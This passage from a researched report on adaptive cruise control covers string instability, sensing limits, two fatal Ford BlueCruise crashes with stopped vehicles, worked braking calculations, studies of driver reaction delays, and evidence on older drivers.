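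The next table uses the same gains as before, 0.1 and 0.6, with τ at one second. The first car's speed swings 10 km/h above and below its average roughly every 12 seconds, which is close to the worst case for these cars.

| Time gap | Growth per car | Speed swing of the eighth car | Hardest braking, first car | Hardest braking, eighth car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 17% | 30 km/h | 1.3 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
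| 1.5 s | 8% | 18 km/h | 1.4 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 1% | 11 km/h | 1.5 m/s² | 1.7 m/s² |

With the shortest gap, the last car has to brake harder than 3.5 m/s², the most that ACC may apply at high speed, even though the first driver braked only very lightly. The last car's driver would have to supply the rest of the braking. At a gap of two seconds the effect nearly disappears, which is another reason to choose a longer setting.

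The exact percentages don't matter because the gains are invented, but growth of this size is realistic. In the eight-vehicle road test by Gunter's group, described earlier, the slowdown grew by about 18% at each car. Long unbroken lines of ACC cars are probably still uncommon, since ordinary traffic mixes them with human drivers, some of whom ease off early and damp the wave.

### Motorcycles, curves and hills

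Motorcycles reflect less radar energy than cars and often travel near the edge of the lane. Zhang and colleagues warn that ACC may miss a motorcycle directly ahead, especially if it is off-centre. The car may then close on the motorcycle while keeping its distance from a larger vehicle farther ahead. Ford, however, designed its ACC to detect motorcycles and bicycles as well as cars.

On a curve, ACC has difficulty working out which vehicle is in its own lane. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, the lane 100 m ahead lies 5 m to one side of a straight line from the car's nose, which is more than a lane's width. The controller can estimate the bend from the steering or from how fast the car is turning, but these describe the road under the car, not the road ahead. ACC may therefore lose the lead vehicle at the start of a bend and speed up, or brake for a lorry in the next lane. Using lane markings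 and detailed maps reduces the problem.

Hills can hide the vehicle ahead, or leave it above or below the sensor's field of view. *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles* (Bavalatti, Kangralkar and colleagues, 2025) lists stationary objects on hills and curves among the things ACC detects poorly. Sudden manoeuvres can have a similar effect. For example, Ford's ACC may not slow for a stationary vehicle when the driver changes lanes abruptly.

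### Bad weather, blocked sensors and low speeds

Heavy rain, fog and low sun can degrade the sensors, and dirt or snow can cover them. If the system detects the blockage, it normally switches off and displays a message, so the driver knows to take over. A partial blockage that it doesn't detect is worse, because the display looks normal even though the sensors have a shorter range.

Cameras are particularly prone to being obstructed. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that Tesla issued updates to detect blocked cameras better and to reduce errors caused by snow or condensation. The updates were for a feature that moves the car remotely, not for ACC, but ACC that relies on a camera also needs a clear view.

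Older systems also stop working below a minimum speed. In the manuals that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, the thresholds for activating ACC ranged from 25 to 45 mph. Below the minimum speed, the driver has to brake, just as a queue is forming. Systems that work down to a standstill don't have this limit.

### Two fatal crashes with stopped vehicles

The Mach-Es in both NTSB cases were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial driving automation. BlueCruise also steers, which makes it easier for drivers to look away than with ACC alone. But it uses the same ACC to control speed, so it has the same sensing limits.

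The first crash happened on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024. A Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V that was stationary in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for about 400 m, or 12 seconds at that speed. By the calculation above, an ACC that recognised the Honda at half that distance could have stopped the Mach-E with its normal braking.

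Neither the car nor its driver braked or steered away. AEB was on but never requested braking. Nobody knows whether the sensors detected the Honda, because the module that should have recorded this saved no data from the crash, possibly because it lost power. The driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car warned him twice to look at the road in the last 30 seconds before the crash, and his final glance ahead lasted 0.2 seconds.

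The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to respond, due to distraction and overreliance on the automation. It named the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. The Honda's driver, who had probably been drinking heavily, may also have contributed by stopping there.

The second crash, eight days later, left a better record. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a Mach-E travelling at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. Both of their drivers died. Shortly before, another car had swerved around the stopped vehicles. The Mach-E's combined radar and camera data show how little the system registered:

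| Time before impact | Vehicle recorded as being ahead |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | A moving vehicle 71 m away, about one lane to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None |
| 0.4 s | A stationary vehicle 15 m away |
| 0.2 s | A stationary vehicle 8 m away |

The moving vehicle was probably the car that had swerved. The system first detected the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, while automatic emergency braking needs 5. The camera never identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection came from radar. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to react.

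The Mach-E's driver was facing forwards but apparently holding a phone in her line of sight. NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal standard of 0.08. It determined that the probable cause was her failure to respond because she was impaired and distracted. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's decision to let the system drive that fast in a work zone. NTSB could not establish when the other car moved aside, so it could not determine whether that car had hidden the Elantra until the last moment.

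Speed also affected whether ACC could have prevented the crash. The sight distance on the road was at least 160 m. At 72 mph, ACC would have needed about 180 m to stop the car, and Ford's restriction prevented it from responding to a stationary vehicle at that speed anyway. At 45 mph, it would have needed less than 80 m and the restriction would not have applied, but it is far from certain that the sensors would have recognised the Elantra in the dark.

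### Do new cars still have these limits?

Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems combining radar and cameras to trigger AEB in conditions like these, where a car approaches a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. It said this was a limitation of sensors across the industry, not just its own. Ford had an interest in saying so because it was under investigation, but the low speeds in the test protocols suggest that few other manufacturers had been asked to demonstrate better performance.

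NHTSA's investigation covers about 129,000 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. In January 2025 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before any recall, after finding that the system's limited ability to detect stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be a factor in the crashes. Federal investigations were still ongoing when the NTSB published its findings at the end of March 2026, according to CBT News' *NTSB faults Ford BlueCruise after two fatal crashes, calls for stricter oversight*.

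The crashed cars ran version 1.0 of Ford's BlueCruise software, and new ones have version 1.4. Dnistran, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, describes fewer disengagements and steadier lane-keeping but doesn't mention any change in how the system responds to stopped vehicles. The article is a news story, not a technical review, so Ford may have improved detection without the article mentioning it.

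Until the federal standard takes effect in 2029, drivers of 2025 and 2026 cars are safest assuming that ACC may not slow for a stopped vehicle at motorway speed. The manual may not describe this limit. The Mach-E's manual warned that ACC was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention that above a certain speed ACC would not brake for a stationary vehicle at all.

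## How late can a driver brake before the benefit is gone?

When the lead vehicle brakes hard, ACC usually starts slowing the car before the driver does, which gives the driver longer to react. At a time gap of 1.5 seconds, this can give the driver about 1.4 seconds more. Drivers lose some or all of that extra time if they brake later because ACC is on, and they gain none if ACC never detects the vehicle ahead. In most experiments drivers reacted more slowly with ACC, but they did not always crash more often.

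### How much time ACC adds

As in the earlier examples, two cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the lead car brakes to a halt at 6 m/s². This time the driver behind brakes slightly harder, at 7 m/s². If ACC is on, it responds after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 3 m/s², the braking limit of the BMW in the Munich study. The following car has no AEB.

At 30 m/s, a gap of 1.5 seconds puts the following car 45 m behind. The lead car needs 75 m to stop, so the follower has 120 m to stop in. Braking at 7 m/s² takes 64 m of that, so a driver without ACC can travel for 1.9 seconds, or 56 m, before braking.

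With ACC on, the car starts slowing before the driver brakes. After 3.3 seconds it has covered 86 m and its speed has dropped to 21.7 m/s (78 km/h). From that speed the driver needs 34 m to stop, which again makes 120 m, so 3.3 seconds is the limit. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way. All times are measured from the moment the lead car starts braking.

| Time gap | Latest braking without ACC | Latest braking with ACC | Time gained | Time gained if ACC takes 1 s to respond |
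|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 1.4 s | 2.1 s | 0.8 s | 0.3 s |
| 1.5 s | 1.9 s | 3.3 s | 1.4 s | 0.8 s |
| 2.0 s | 2.4 s | 4.6 s | 2.2 s | 1.4 s |

The time gained (calculated before rounding) is the break-even delay. If ACC delays a driver's braking by more than this, the driver would have been safer without it.

The gain depends on how quickly ACC responds. Each extra half second of response time reduces the benefit as much as shortening the gap by half a second. If ACC took two seconds to respond, in line with the track measurements at AstaZero, it would add nothing at a gap of 1.5 seconds, because it would start braking after the last moment when an unassisted driver could brake in time. Cars may respond faster to hard braking than they did in those tests, but a response time of 0.5 seconds is optimistic.

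However, the table compares manual driving and ACC at the same gap, and most drivers keep a longer gap with ACC. The Dutch freeway study found gaps of roughly 1.0 seconds in manual driving and 1.2 seconds with ACC in dense traffic. A driver with those gaps gains 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8.

At a gap of 1.5 seconds with ACC on, a driver who brakes a tenth of a second past the limit hits the lead car at a closing speed of 15 km/h. The speed rises to 33 km/h if the driver is half a second late and 46 km/h if the driver is one second late. Without ACC, the limit comes earlier, and a driver who brakes one second past it hits the lead car at 57 km/h. The system's braking therefore reduces the force of the crash even when it doesn't prevent it.

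### When ACC does not respond at all

If ACC fails to detect the vehicle ahead, the car holds its speed and the limits in the "without ACC" column apply. The break-even delay is then zero, so a driver who brakes any later than they would have without ACC is worse off.

The same is true of a stationary vehicle that ACC ignores. At 30 m/s, a car travels 3 m every tenth of a second. If a driver who would have stopped just short of a queue without ACC brakes half a second later because of relying on it, the car hits the queue at 52 km/h. With a delay of a full second, the impact speed is 74 km/h. The impact is worse still if the lead vehicle has just moved aside and ACC is accelerating towards its set speed.

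For the same driver with the same delay, ACC can therefore help when the lead vehicle brakes hard and be harmful when a queue appears. Whether it helps overall depends on how often each situation occurs, which none of the experiments described here measured.

### What AEB changes

AEB can compensate for a driver who brakes late, and it does so better when ACC has already slowed the car. In the worked example with a gap of 1.5 seconds, if the driver never brakes and AEB starts braking at 7 m/s² when the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds, the car without ACC hits the lead car at a closing speed of 52 km/h and the car with ACC at 32 km/h. If AEB can reach 9 m/s², which requires a dry road and good tyres, the car with ACC just stops in time, while the car without it still crashes at 38 km/h.

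The trigger point is an assumption, because each manufacturer chooses its own. But in this kind of emergency, a driver's delay does much less harm in a car with both systems than the first table suggests.

AEB is a less reliable backup when ACC has missed an obstacle, because the two systems often share sensors. In the two fatal Mach-E crashes, neither system braked for the stopped vehicle.

### When ACC brakes too gently

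The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tested this situation in a driving simulator with cooperative ACC, in which cars also exchange radio messages so that a whole line of them can start braking almost at once. Its *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (2016) describes two of the experiments.

In the first, drivers followed 1.1 seconds behind the car ahead in a line of cars. The leader suddenly braked at 1 g (9.8 m/s²), about as hard as a car can, because of a crash that the participants couldn't see. Of the 11 people driving manually, 5 hit the car ahead, compared with 1 of the 12 using cooperative ACC.

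This is some of the best evidence that such a system can help, but the comparison was uneven. The participants with cooperative ACC heard an alarm as their car began to brake at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²). The manual drivers had no alarm, and the brake lights of the car ahead came on 1.9 seconds after it had begun to slow. The manual drivers also had a display of their following distance to look at, and they watched the road 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the cooperative ACC group.

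FHWA therefore ran another experiment to separate the effects of the alarm and the braking. It put 112 new participants into four groups of 28, all travelling at 70 mph with a gap of 1.1 seconds. This time the car directly ahead slowed at 0.4 g for one second, with its brake lights on, and then braked at 1 g. The third column of the table gives the latest moment a driver could brake and still stop in time, counted from when the car ahead began to slow and calculated as in the worked example.

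| Group | What the car did by itself | Latest braking (calculated) | Did it reduce crashes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ACC | Slowed at about 0.2 g, no alarm | 1.3 s | Comparison group |
| Alarm only | Sounded an alarm, no braking | 1.0 s | No |
| Braking only | Braked at 0.4 g, no alarm | 2.8 s | No |
| Braking and alarm | Braked at 0.4 g with an alarm | 2.8 s | Yes |

The stronger braking gave drivers about 1.5 seconds more than ordinary ACC did, but without the alarm it did not reduce crashes. Drivers reacted later when the car braked by itself, and about half of those without an alarm took too long. On these figures, their delay used up most or all of the extra time. With 28 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it should have detected one as large as in the first experiment.

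FHWA's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (2017) reports a follow-up with 93 drivers, who had automated braking at 0.4 g and no alarm apart from exaggerated engine noise. After about 20 minutes of uneventful driving, the line of vehicles braked hard. At a gap of 1.1 seconds, 30 of 49 drivers (61%) crashed, compared with 35 of 44 (80%) at 0.6 seconds.

Drivers following at 0.6 seconds pressed the brake on average 2.77 seconds after the crashing vehicle entered the lane ahead, compared with 4.88 seconds for the others. This suggests that a very short gap keeps drivers more alert, but not enough to make up for the lost distance. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because if late drivers pressed the brake only on impact, those with the shorter gap would have recorded earlier times simply because they crashed earlier.

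The follow-up had no manual group, so it can't show whether those drivers would have done better driving manually. It does show that people cope poorly with a rare emergency when the car gives them a weak cue. In an earlier experiment with the same gap and automated braking, but with an alarm, only one of 12 drivers crashed, although the car directly ahead also took longer to begin its hardest braking.

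Experienced ACC users did much better in an NHTSA-sponsored study. In *Evaluation of Adaptive Cruise Control Interface Requirements*, Moeckli, Brown and colleagues (2015) recruited 24 owners of Toyota and Lexus models with ACC and had them drive a simulator with a copy of that system, which could brake at up to 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²). The drivers responded in 67 of 71 critical events, in which the lead vehicle braked hard.

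Drivers also tended to take over before the system alerted them. The study included four events per driver (three with hard braking and one with a car cutting in), or 96 in total, designed to exceed the system's braking limit and set off an alert. The alert sounded only 17 times, mainly because most drivers had already switched ACC off. In 9 of those 17 cases, the driver was already reacting. Only one driver ignored the alert, and did so twice. That driver had said beforehand that ACC would not give a warning when the car got too close.

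This result is reassuring about drivers who know their system, but less so about drivers in general. The participants met many events in a short time, so they had reason to expect trouble, whereas FHWA's drivers met a single emergency after a long quiet stretch. This study had no comparison with manual driving either. Responding is also a weak measure, since a driver who brakes too late still counts as having responded.

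Another NHTSA report compared driving without ACC to driving with ACC that gave one of four combinations of signals when it reached its braking limit. In severe braking, only one combination led to slower reactions than driving without ACC. It added a vibrating seat and a brief pulse of the brakes to the sound and visual display. Minimum time to collision and maximum braking were similar with all four combinations. The slower group therefore did not come noticeably closer to a crash, as one would expect from a delay shorter than the break-even point.

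### When another car cuts in

A car cutting in is a more ordinary test, because it often happens to drivers who use ACC. Larsson, Kircher and Hultgren (2014), in *Learning from experience*, tested 31 people in a simulator, 10 of them new to ACC. Each person drove manually, with ACC, and with ACC plus automatic steering.

Both novices and experienced users responded more slowly to the cut-in with ACC on, but the delay was smaller for experienced users. Adding automatic steering made no difference. Larsson and colleagues concluded that drivers have to learn how to respond to hazards when using ACC, not just what its limits are.

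Results from real roads are more favourable. In one analysis of field-test recordings, drivers responded faster to a cut-in when ACC was on than when it was off. They may have learned that ACC handles cut-ins badly and stepped in early, or they may have used ACC on roads where cut-ins were easier to see coming. A simulator avoids the problem of road choice because every driver meets the same event, but its participants have had less time to learn how ACC handles cut-ins.

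NHTSA judged ACC "benign from a traffic safety perspective" after its main field test of the system, which covered several weeks of ordinary driving by 96 people. That is a fair description of ACC in those conditions, but such a test contains too few real emergencies to show how drivers handle them.

### When ACC misses the obstacle

The least favourable results come from situations where ACC doesn't respond. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), 26 people drove a simulated motorway once manually and once with ACC. On both drives they came upon a stationary vehicle in their lane. The risk of collision was higher with ACC, both for regular ACC users and for people who had never used it.

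This study is important because it compared each driver with themselves and tested the most dangerous limit of ACC. It is consistent with the same lead author's earlier finding of safer gaps in normal traffic, because a gap setting only helps when the car is following a lead vehicle.

Sudden faults can produce the same result. In a 1997 simulator experiment by Stanton, Young and McCaulder, ACC unexpectedly accelerated, and 4 of the 12 drivers did not regain control in time and crashed. Modern systems rarely fail like this, but ACC can speed up in a similar way when it stops detecting the lead vehicle.

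Rudin-Brown and Parker (2004) had eighteen experienced drivers follow a lead vehicle on a test track, without ACC at an average gap of 2 seconds and with ACC set to 1.4 and 2.4 seconds. With ACC, the drivers completed more of a secondary task per minute but took longer to respond in a hazard detection task. They also wandered more within their lane. Both distraction and wandering were greater among people who scored high on a scale of sensation seeking.

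The researchers also simulated an ACC failure in the 2.4-second condition. Drivers who tend to believe that events are outside their control intervened more slowly than those who believe the opposite. Drivers' trust in ACC had risen with use, and the failure did not reduce it.

ACC's longer setting kept a gap 0.4 seconds longer than drivers kept on their own, and its shorter setting kept one 0.6 seconds shorter. When ACC fails without warning, any extra gap is the only benefit the driver gets from it. Braking more than 0.4 seconds later than without ACC would therefore cancel the benefit of the longer setting. With the shorter setting, the driver has less time to brake from the start.

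*Quantifying Drivers' Responses to Failures of Semi-autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Shen, 2016) measured such a delay, though with automated steering as well as ACC. Shen and Neyens published the experiment in a journal in 2017. Of the 48 drivers, aged 18 to 25, half drove a simulator manually and half used both systems. Twice during the drive, a gust of wind pushed the car towards the shoulder, and in the automated group the steering system failed at the same moment without warning.

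| Measure | Manual driving | ACC and automated steering |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first steering correction | 0.69 s | 1.27 s |
| Average time outside the lane | 2.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Average glance at the in-car screen | 1.25 s | 5.12 s |

The difference in reaction time was 0.58 seconds. If ACC responds within half a second, this is less than the break-even delay, even at a gap of 1.0 seconds. But if the car were travelling at 30 m/s and ACC did not respond to a stopped vehicle ahead, the same delay would cause a driver who would otherwise have barely stopped in time to hit it at about 56 km/h.

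The true delay was probably longer, because Shen excluded two people who never responded to the failure and were presumably among the least attentive. Drivers can also feel a sudden push to the side, but they get no such cue when a car keeps its speed towards a queue. The result applies only loosely to ACC alone, since a driver who still has to steer can't look away for five seconds at a time without leaving the lane.

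*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* examined whether drivers respond differently when they have already experienced a system's limits. When the system failed near a speed-limit sign on the fifth drive, 15 of 23 drivers with this experience intervened only after passing the sign. Four of them came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and one crashed. Even so, the experienced group reacted faster than a group whose system had worked perfectly until then. The two groups took part in separate studies, so other differences between them may have contributed.

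### What happens after the driver takes over

Braking does not end the danger immediately. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of drivers on real roads taking over from partial driving automation. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the lead vehicle when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

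When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off. Braking has to reach a certain strength before time to collision begins to recover. The follower must slow down faster than the lead vehicle by at least

(closing speed)² / distance

A car closing at 10 m/s from 30 m away has a time to collision of 3 seconds. Its driver has to brake 3.3 m/s² harder than the lead vehicle just to keep that time from falling. If the lead vehicle is itself braking at 3 m/s², the driver has to brake at 6.3 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. Time to collision can therefore keep falling if the driver brakes gently at first.

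The worked example assumes that the driver brakes at full strength immediately. Any time the driver takes to reach full braking must be subtracted from the break-even delay.

Most of these takeovers were not close calls. Overall, the median minimum time to collision fell from 12.8 to 8.7 seconds, which is still comfortable. Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 cases they selected for signs of danger. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its lane. In 40% of those 323 cases, time to collision afterwards fell below 2 seconds, and in 17% the driver braked harder than 5 m/s².

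In about 30% of the rapid approaches, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible on video but missing from the recorded sensor data, or appeared there late or inconsistently. Some of these drivers may have been making up for a system that had not properly detected the vehicle. The recordings can't confirm this, because they don't show which vehicle the factory system had selected to follow.

The drivers in these data had an openpilot-based recorder in their car, and many had volunteered their drives, so they probably know more about driver assistance than most drivers. Wang and Zhou had no matching sample of manual driving, and time to collision usually keeps falling for a moment after any driver starts to brake, so their figures don't show that automation made these drivers brake late.

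Drivers can also compensate for braking late. In *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations*, researchers blocked participants' view in a simulator for two seconds and told them to brake once it cleared. They braked later but harder, and the minimum gap hardly changed. This works only if the driver can still brake harder. In a mild slowdown, a two-second delay may only reduce comfort, but the driver in the worked example is already braking at 7 m/s² and can't make up much of the delay.

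In a Swedish experiment with faulty ACC, drivers tended to change lanes rather than brake. Steering can avoid a crash when it is too late to stop, if the next lane is empty.

### Why drivers brake late

Part of the delay comes from ACC's own braking, which makes the approach look less urgent. In the worked example with a 1.5-second gap, the time to collision two seconds after the lead car starts braking is 2.8 seconds without ACC and 4.9 seconds with it. A driver who always brakes when time to collision falls to 3 seconds would brake 1.9 seconds after the lead car without ACC and 2.8 seconds after it with ACC, a delay of 0.9 seconds.

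This driver is equally attentive in both cases and is still better off with ACC, because the added delay is shorter than the break-even delay of 1.4 seconds. A longer reaction time therefore does not by itself show that a driver is inattentive or in greater danger. Crashes and minimum time to collision are better measures of danger.

Drivers may also wait deliberately to see whether the system will cope. *Quantifying Drivers' Use of In-Vehicle Systems* (Xiong, 2013) describes the driver as a supervisor who has to watch both the road and ACC, and override ACC when necessary. Before braking, the driver therefore also has to judge whether the car is already braking enough. That is hard to judge from gentle braking, which feels the same at first whether the lead vehicle is slowing slightly or stopping completely.

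Wang and Zhou found signs of this kind of judgement on real roads. They fitted a model to the way people braked after taking over, then used it to predict how a human would have driven in the second before. The more the car closed in on the vehicle ahead beyond that prediction, the more likely the driver was to take over in the next quarter of a second. Drivers seem to tolerate the system until it closes in more than they would have. But this measure barely improved predictions of when they would take over, so it is only one factor among several.

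Inattention is another cause, and it has the most serious consequences. In the worked example with a 1.5-second gap, the car with ACC hits the lead car after 5.0 seconds if the driver never brakes. A driver who looked at the screen just as the lead car braked, for as long as the average glance in Shen's automated group, would still be looking at it on impact. The extra time from gentle braking does not make up for glances that long.

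ACC doesn't always draw attention away from the road. In FHWA's first experiment, drivers with cooperative ACC watched the road more than manual drivers did, probably because the manual drivers had an extra display. Drivers in the test-track study had attention to spare with ACC, but the experimenters gave them the secondary task, so the study doesn't show that they would choose to use a phone.

Many drivers also overestimate what ACC can do. Of the 24 experienced users in the study by Moeckli and colleagues, 18 thought ACC would slow or stop the car for a stopped vehicle. Only 2 knew theirs would not detect one, and 4 were unsure. Moeckli and colleagues also cite the survey by Jenness's group, in which 43% of owners said ACC would work well or perfectly to help them avoid a stopped vehicle. Owners with more experience were more likely to say so.

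Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that ACC users' beliefs about how the system would respond to the stationary vehicle correlated strongly with the safety margin they kept. Their general trust in ACC made no difference. Trust may still matter in some situations, since Moeckli and colleagues cite research by Rajaonah's group in which drivers with greater trust had a shorter minimum gap when another vehicle cut in. A driver can reasonably trust a system that nearly always works and still brake in time if they know which situations it doesn't handle.

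A driver can know about a limit and still respond too late. On a residential street in the simulator, three of Moeckli's drivers responded too late to a stopped vehicle, including one of the two who had answered the question correctly. All three were in the group with the least ACC experience. Most of the experienced users were wrong about the limit but still braked in time, presumably because they were watching the road.

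The driver's foot position may add a further delay. In manual driving, the right foot is normally on the accelerator, and lifting it slows the car at once. With ACC on, the foot can rest on the floor, so the driver has to find the brake pedal before the car slows. This probably adds a few tenths of a second, which is a large part of the break-even delay at a gap of 1.0 seconds.

Drivers prepare to brake when they can see a reason to. In FHWA's follow-up, drivers with the 0.6-second gap were more likely to hold a foot over the brake as another car merged in front of them. Only 3 of the 93 drivers had a foot there before the emergency, which nobody could have foreseen.

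## Does it help older drivers?

Nobody appears to have measured whether ACC changes how often older drivers crash. Older owners use it more than younger ones and tend to choose the longest gap, which is encouraging. The common warning that ACC makes older drivers brake late is based almost entirely on experiments with younger people. The main road study of drivers in their seventies is too small to confirm or refute it.

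### Why age might matter

Older drivers have more to gain from avoiding a crash because they are more likely to die in one. *Examining Seniors' Adaptation to Mixed Function Automated Vehicles* (Liang, Antin and colleagues, 2021) reports that older drivers' death rate per mile is 60% to 95% higher than that of younger drivers, largely because their bodies are more fragile. The overall crash rate per mile also starts to rise when drivers are in their sixties. If ACC lowers the speed of an impact, it helps a driver of 75 more than one of 40, but hitting a stopped vehicle that ACC does not respond to is also more dangerous for the older driver.

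Reactions slow with age, though perhaps by less than people assume. Liang (2023), in *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Older Drivers*, cites research in which older drivers took about 0.17 seconds longer to brake or accelerate after an audible warning. At 30 m/s, a car covers 5 m in that time. If a younger driver braking at 7 m/s² would just stop short of a queue, an older driver who braked equally hard but 0.17 seconds later would hit it at about 30 km/h.

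Older drivers don't always react more slowly when driving. Eby, Molnar and colleagues (2016), in *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers*, reviewed simulator experiments with forward collision warning (FCW). Older participants had slower reactions in laboratory tests but responded to an impending collision as quickly as younger ones. The older participants also drove more slowly and stayed farther behind the vehicle ahead.

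Lower speed can more than make up for a slower reaction. Antin, Klauer and colleagues found in *Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation* that drivers in their seventies drove 5.2 mph slower on average than middle-aged drivers. Suppose a younger driver travels at 67 mph (30 m/s) and reacts in 1.5 seconds, while an older driver travels 5.2 mph slower and reacts in 1.67 seconds. If both brake at 7 m/s², the younger driver needs 109 m to stop and the older driver needs 101 m.

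The choice of ACC setting matters more for older drivers because they keep longer gaps. In the earlier worked example, where the lead vehicle brakes to a halt, an older driver who normally leaves 2.5 seconds could wait 2.9 seconds before braking without ACC. With ACC set to 2.0 seconds, that driver can wait 1.7 seconds longer if ACC responds within half a second, but half a second less if it doesn't respond at all. With a setting of 1.5 seconds, the driver gains 0.4 seconds if ACC responds within half a second, but loses 0.2 seconds if it takes a full second. With a setting of 1.0 seconds, the driver has less time even if ACC responds within half a second. A driver who normally follows at one second would gain time at every setting when ACC works and lose none when it doesn't.

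### Fewer of their crashes may be the kind ACC can prevent

ACC can prevent a crash only when the older driver would otherwise have run into the vehicle ahead. None of the studies described here gives the share of older drivers' crashes that are of this type. That share is probably smaller than for other drivers, because older drivers have particular trouble judging gaps in crossing traffic and noticing vehicles coming from the side at junctions. In the United States, collisions with another vehicle at a junction make up roughly a third or more of fatal crashes among drivers aged 80 and over, compared with about a fifth among drivers under 60.

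Those figures cover only fatal crashes, so they can't be compared directly with the 28% of all police-reported crashes that are rear-end crashes. But if the share of crashes that involve running into the vehicle ahead were a third smaller for older drivers than for other people, the most that ACC could prevent would also be a third lower than the earlier estimate, which was only about 1% of all crashes on interstates even for fairly frequent users.

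Older drivers also tend to avoid the roads where ACC is most useful. Liang and colleagues cite research showing that they drive less on high-speed roads, on long trips, in rush hour and at night. In their own road study, only about 6% of trips by drivers in their seventies averaged 85 km/h or more, which the researchers used as a sign of substantial motorway driving.

### Older owners use it more and choose longer gaps

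Eby and colleagues searched three databases for research on 12 technologies and reviewed 38 publications on ACC. They summarised the results in words instead of combining them statistically, because randomised controlled trials are rare in traffic safety research. For some technologies, they also included studies that did not look specifically at older drivers, because so few did.

The best evidence on older drivers' use of ACC comes from an early US field test by Fancher and colleagues, which gave 108 people a car with ACC for up to five weeks. A third of them were aged 60 to 70, and this group used the system most. Surveys of ACC owners found the same pattern, and older owners who could set the gap tended to choose the longest one. Older participants in the 96-driver US field test described earlier also favoured the longest setting.

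A longer setting gives the driver more time to brake, but preferring one doesn't show that ACC lengthened older drivers' gaps. People who choose the longest setting probably leave plenty of room without ACC. Between a third and a half of the owners surveyed said they followed less closely with ACC, but that figure covers all ages.

Eby and colleagues also report lower stress and workload, along with poorer awareness of what is happening on the road. Stanton and Young found both in a simulator study of 110 people aged 18 to 73. The study included older drivers but has no separate result for them, so it can't show whether ACC relieves or distracts them more than others.

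### Who was tested for late braking?

Eby and colleagues conclude that using ACC can lead older adults to brake late in critical events, but the studies they describe included few people old enough to support this conclusion.

| Study | Participants | Result with ACC on |
|---|---|---|
| Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis, simulator | 38 people aged 25 to 60 | Smaller minimum gaps and harder braking |
| Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, simulator | 26 people aged 33 to 61 | Higher risk of hitting a stopped vehicle |
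| Rudin-Brown and Parker, test track | 18 people aged 21 to 34 | Slower responses in a hazard detection task |
| Fancher and colleagues, ordinary roads | 108 people, a third of them aged 60 to 70 | Stronger deceleration, but no crashes while ACC was on |

Nobody in the three experiments was over 61, so none of them tested drivers aged 65 or above. The field test had about 36 people in their sixties, but it measured how hard the car slowed, not whether the driver braked too late. Its researchers thought drivers supervised ACC by noticing a problem when the car braked on its own, waiting to see whether ACC would solve it, and stepping in if it didn't. The researchers concluded that ACC was safe.

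The late-braking claim is therefore a guess based on younger drivers' behaviour. It's a reasonable guess, since nothing about ageing should protect people from relying on ACC too much. But the braking delay could be longer in older drivers because of their slower reactions, or shorter because of their more cautious habits.

The evidence for overconfidence is somewhat better, because older drivers made up between 31% and 50% of those in the owner surveys. About 40% of owners wrongly believed ACC would help them avoid a stopped vehicle in their lane. Eby and colleagues don't report whether older owners were more likely to believe this than younger ones.

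They rate the overall value of ACC for older drivers as moderate, provided the drivers get proper training, the car also has FCW, or both. That seems fair for 2016, when many cars with ACC still lacked automatic emergency braking (AEB).

Research since then has not filled the gap. Liang cites a 2020 review by Furlan and others, which covered 324 studies on how driver-assistance systems affect driving. Only 3%, or about ten, focused on older drivers. About half included a mix of ages, but not all of these compared the age groups.

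### Eighteen drivers in Virginia

The most direct evidence comes from a Virginia Tech study of nine men and nine women aged 70 to 79. Each drove an Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes or Volvo for six weeks as if it were their own. The cars had ACC, lane keeping assistance and warnings for blind spots and lane departure, none of which the participants had used before. They began with a training session of 1.5 to 3 hours, far more than most buyers get.

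Liang and colleagues compared 34 trips driven with ACC on for more than half the time with 494 trips driven without it. All trips lasted more than ten minutes. An event in the table is an acceleration of at least 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²) in the direction stated, and the figures are averages across trips. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if ACC had no effect.

| Measure | Without ACC | With ACC | p-value |
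|---|---|---|---|
| Strong accelerations per 100 km | 13.6 | 3.4 | below 0.001 |
| Highest acceleration in a trip | 0.39 g | 0.35 g | 0.02 |
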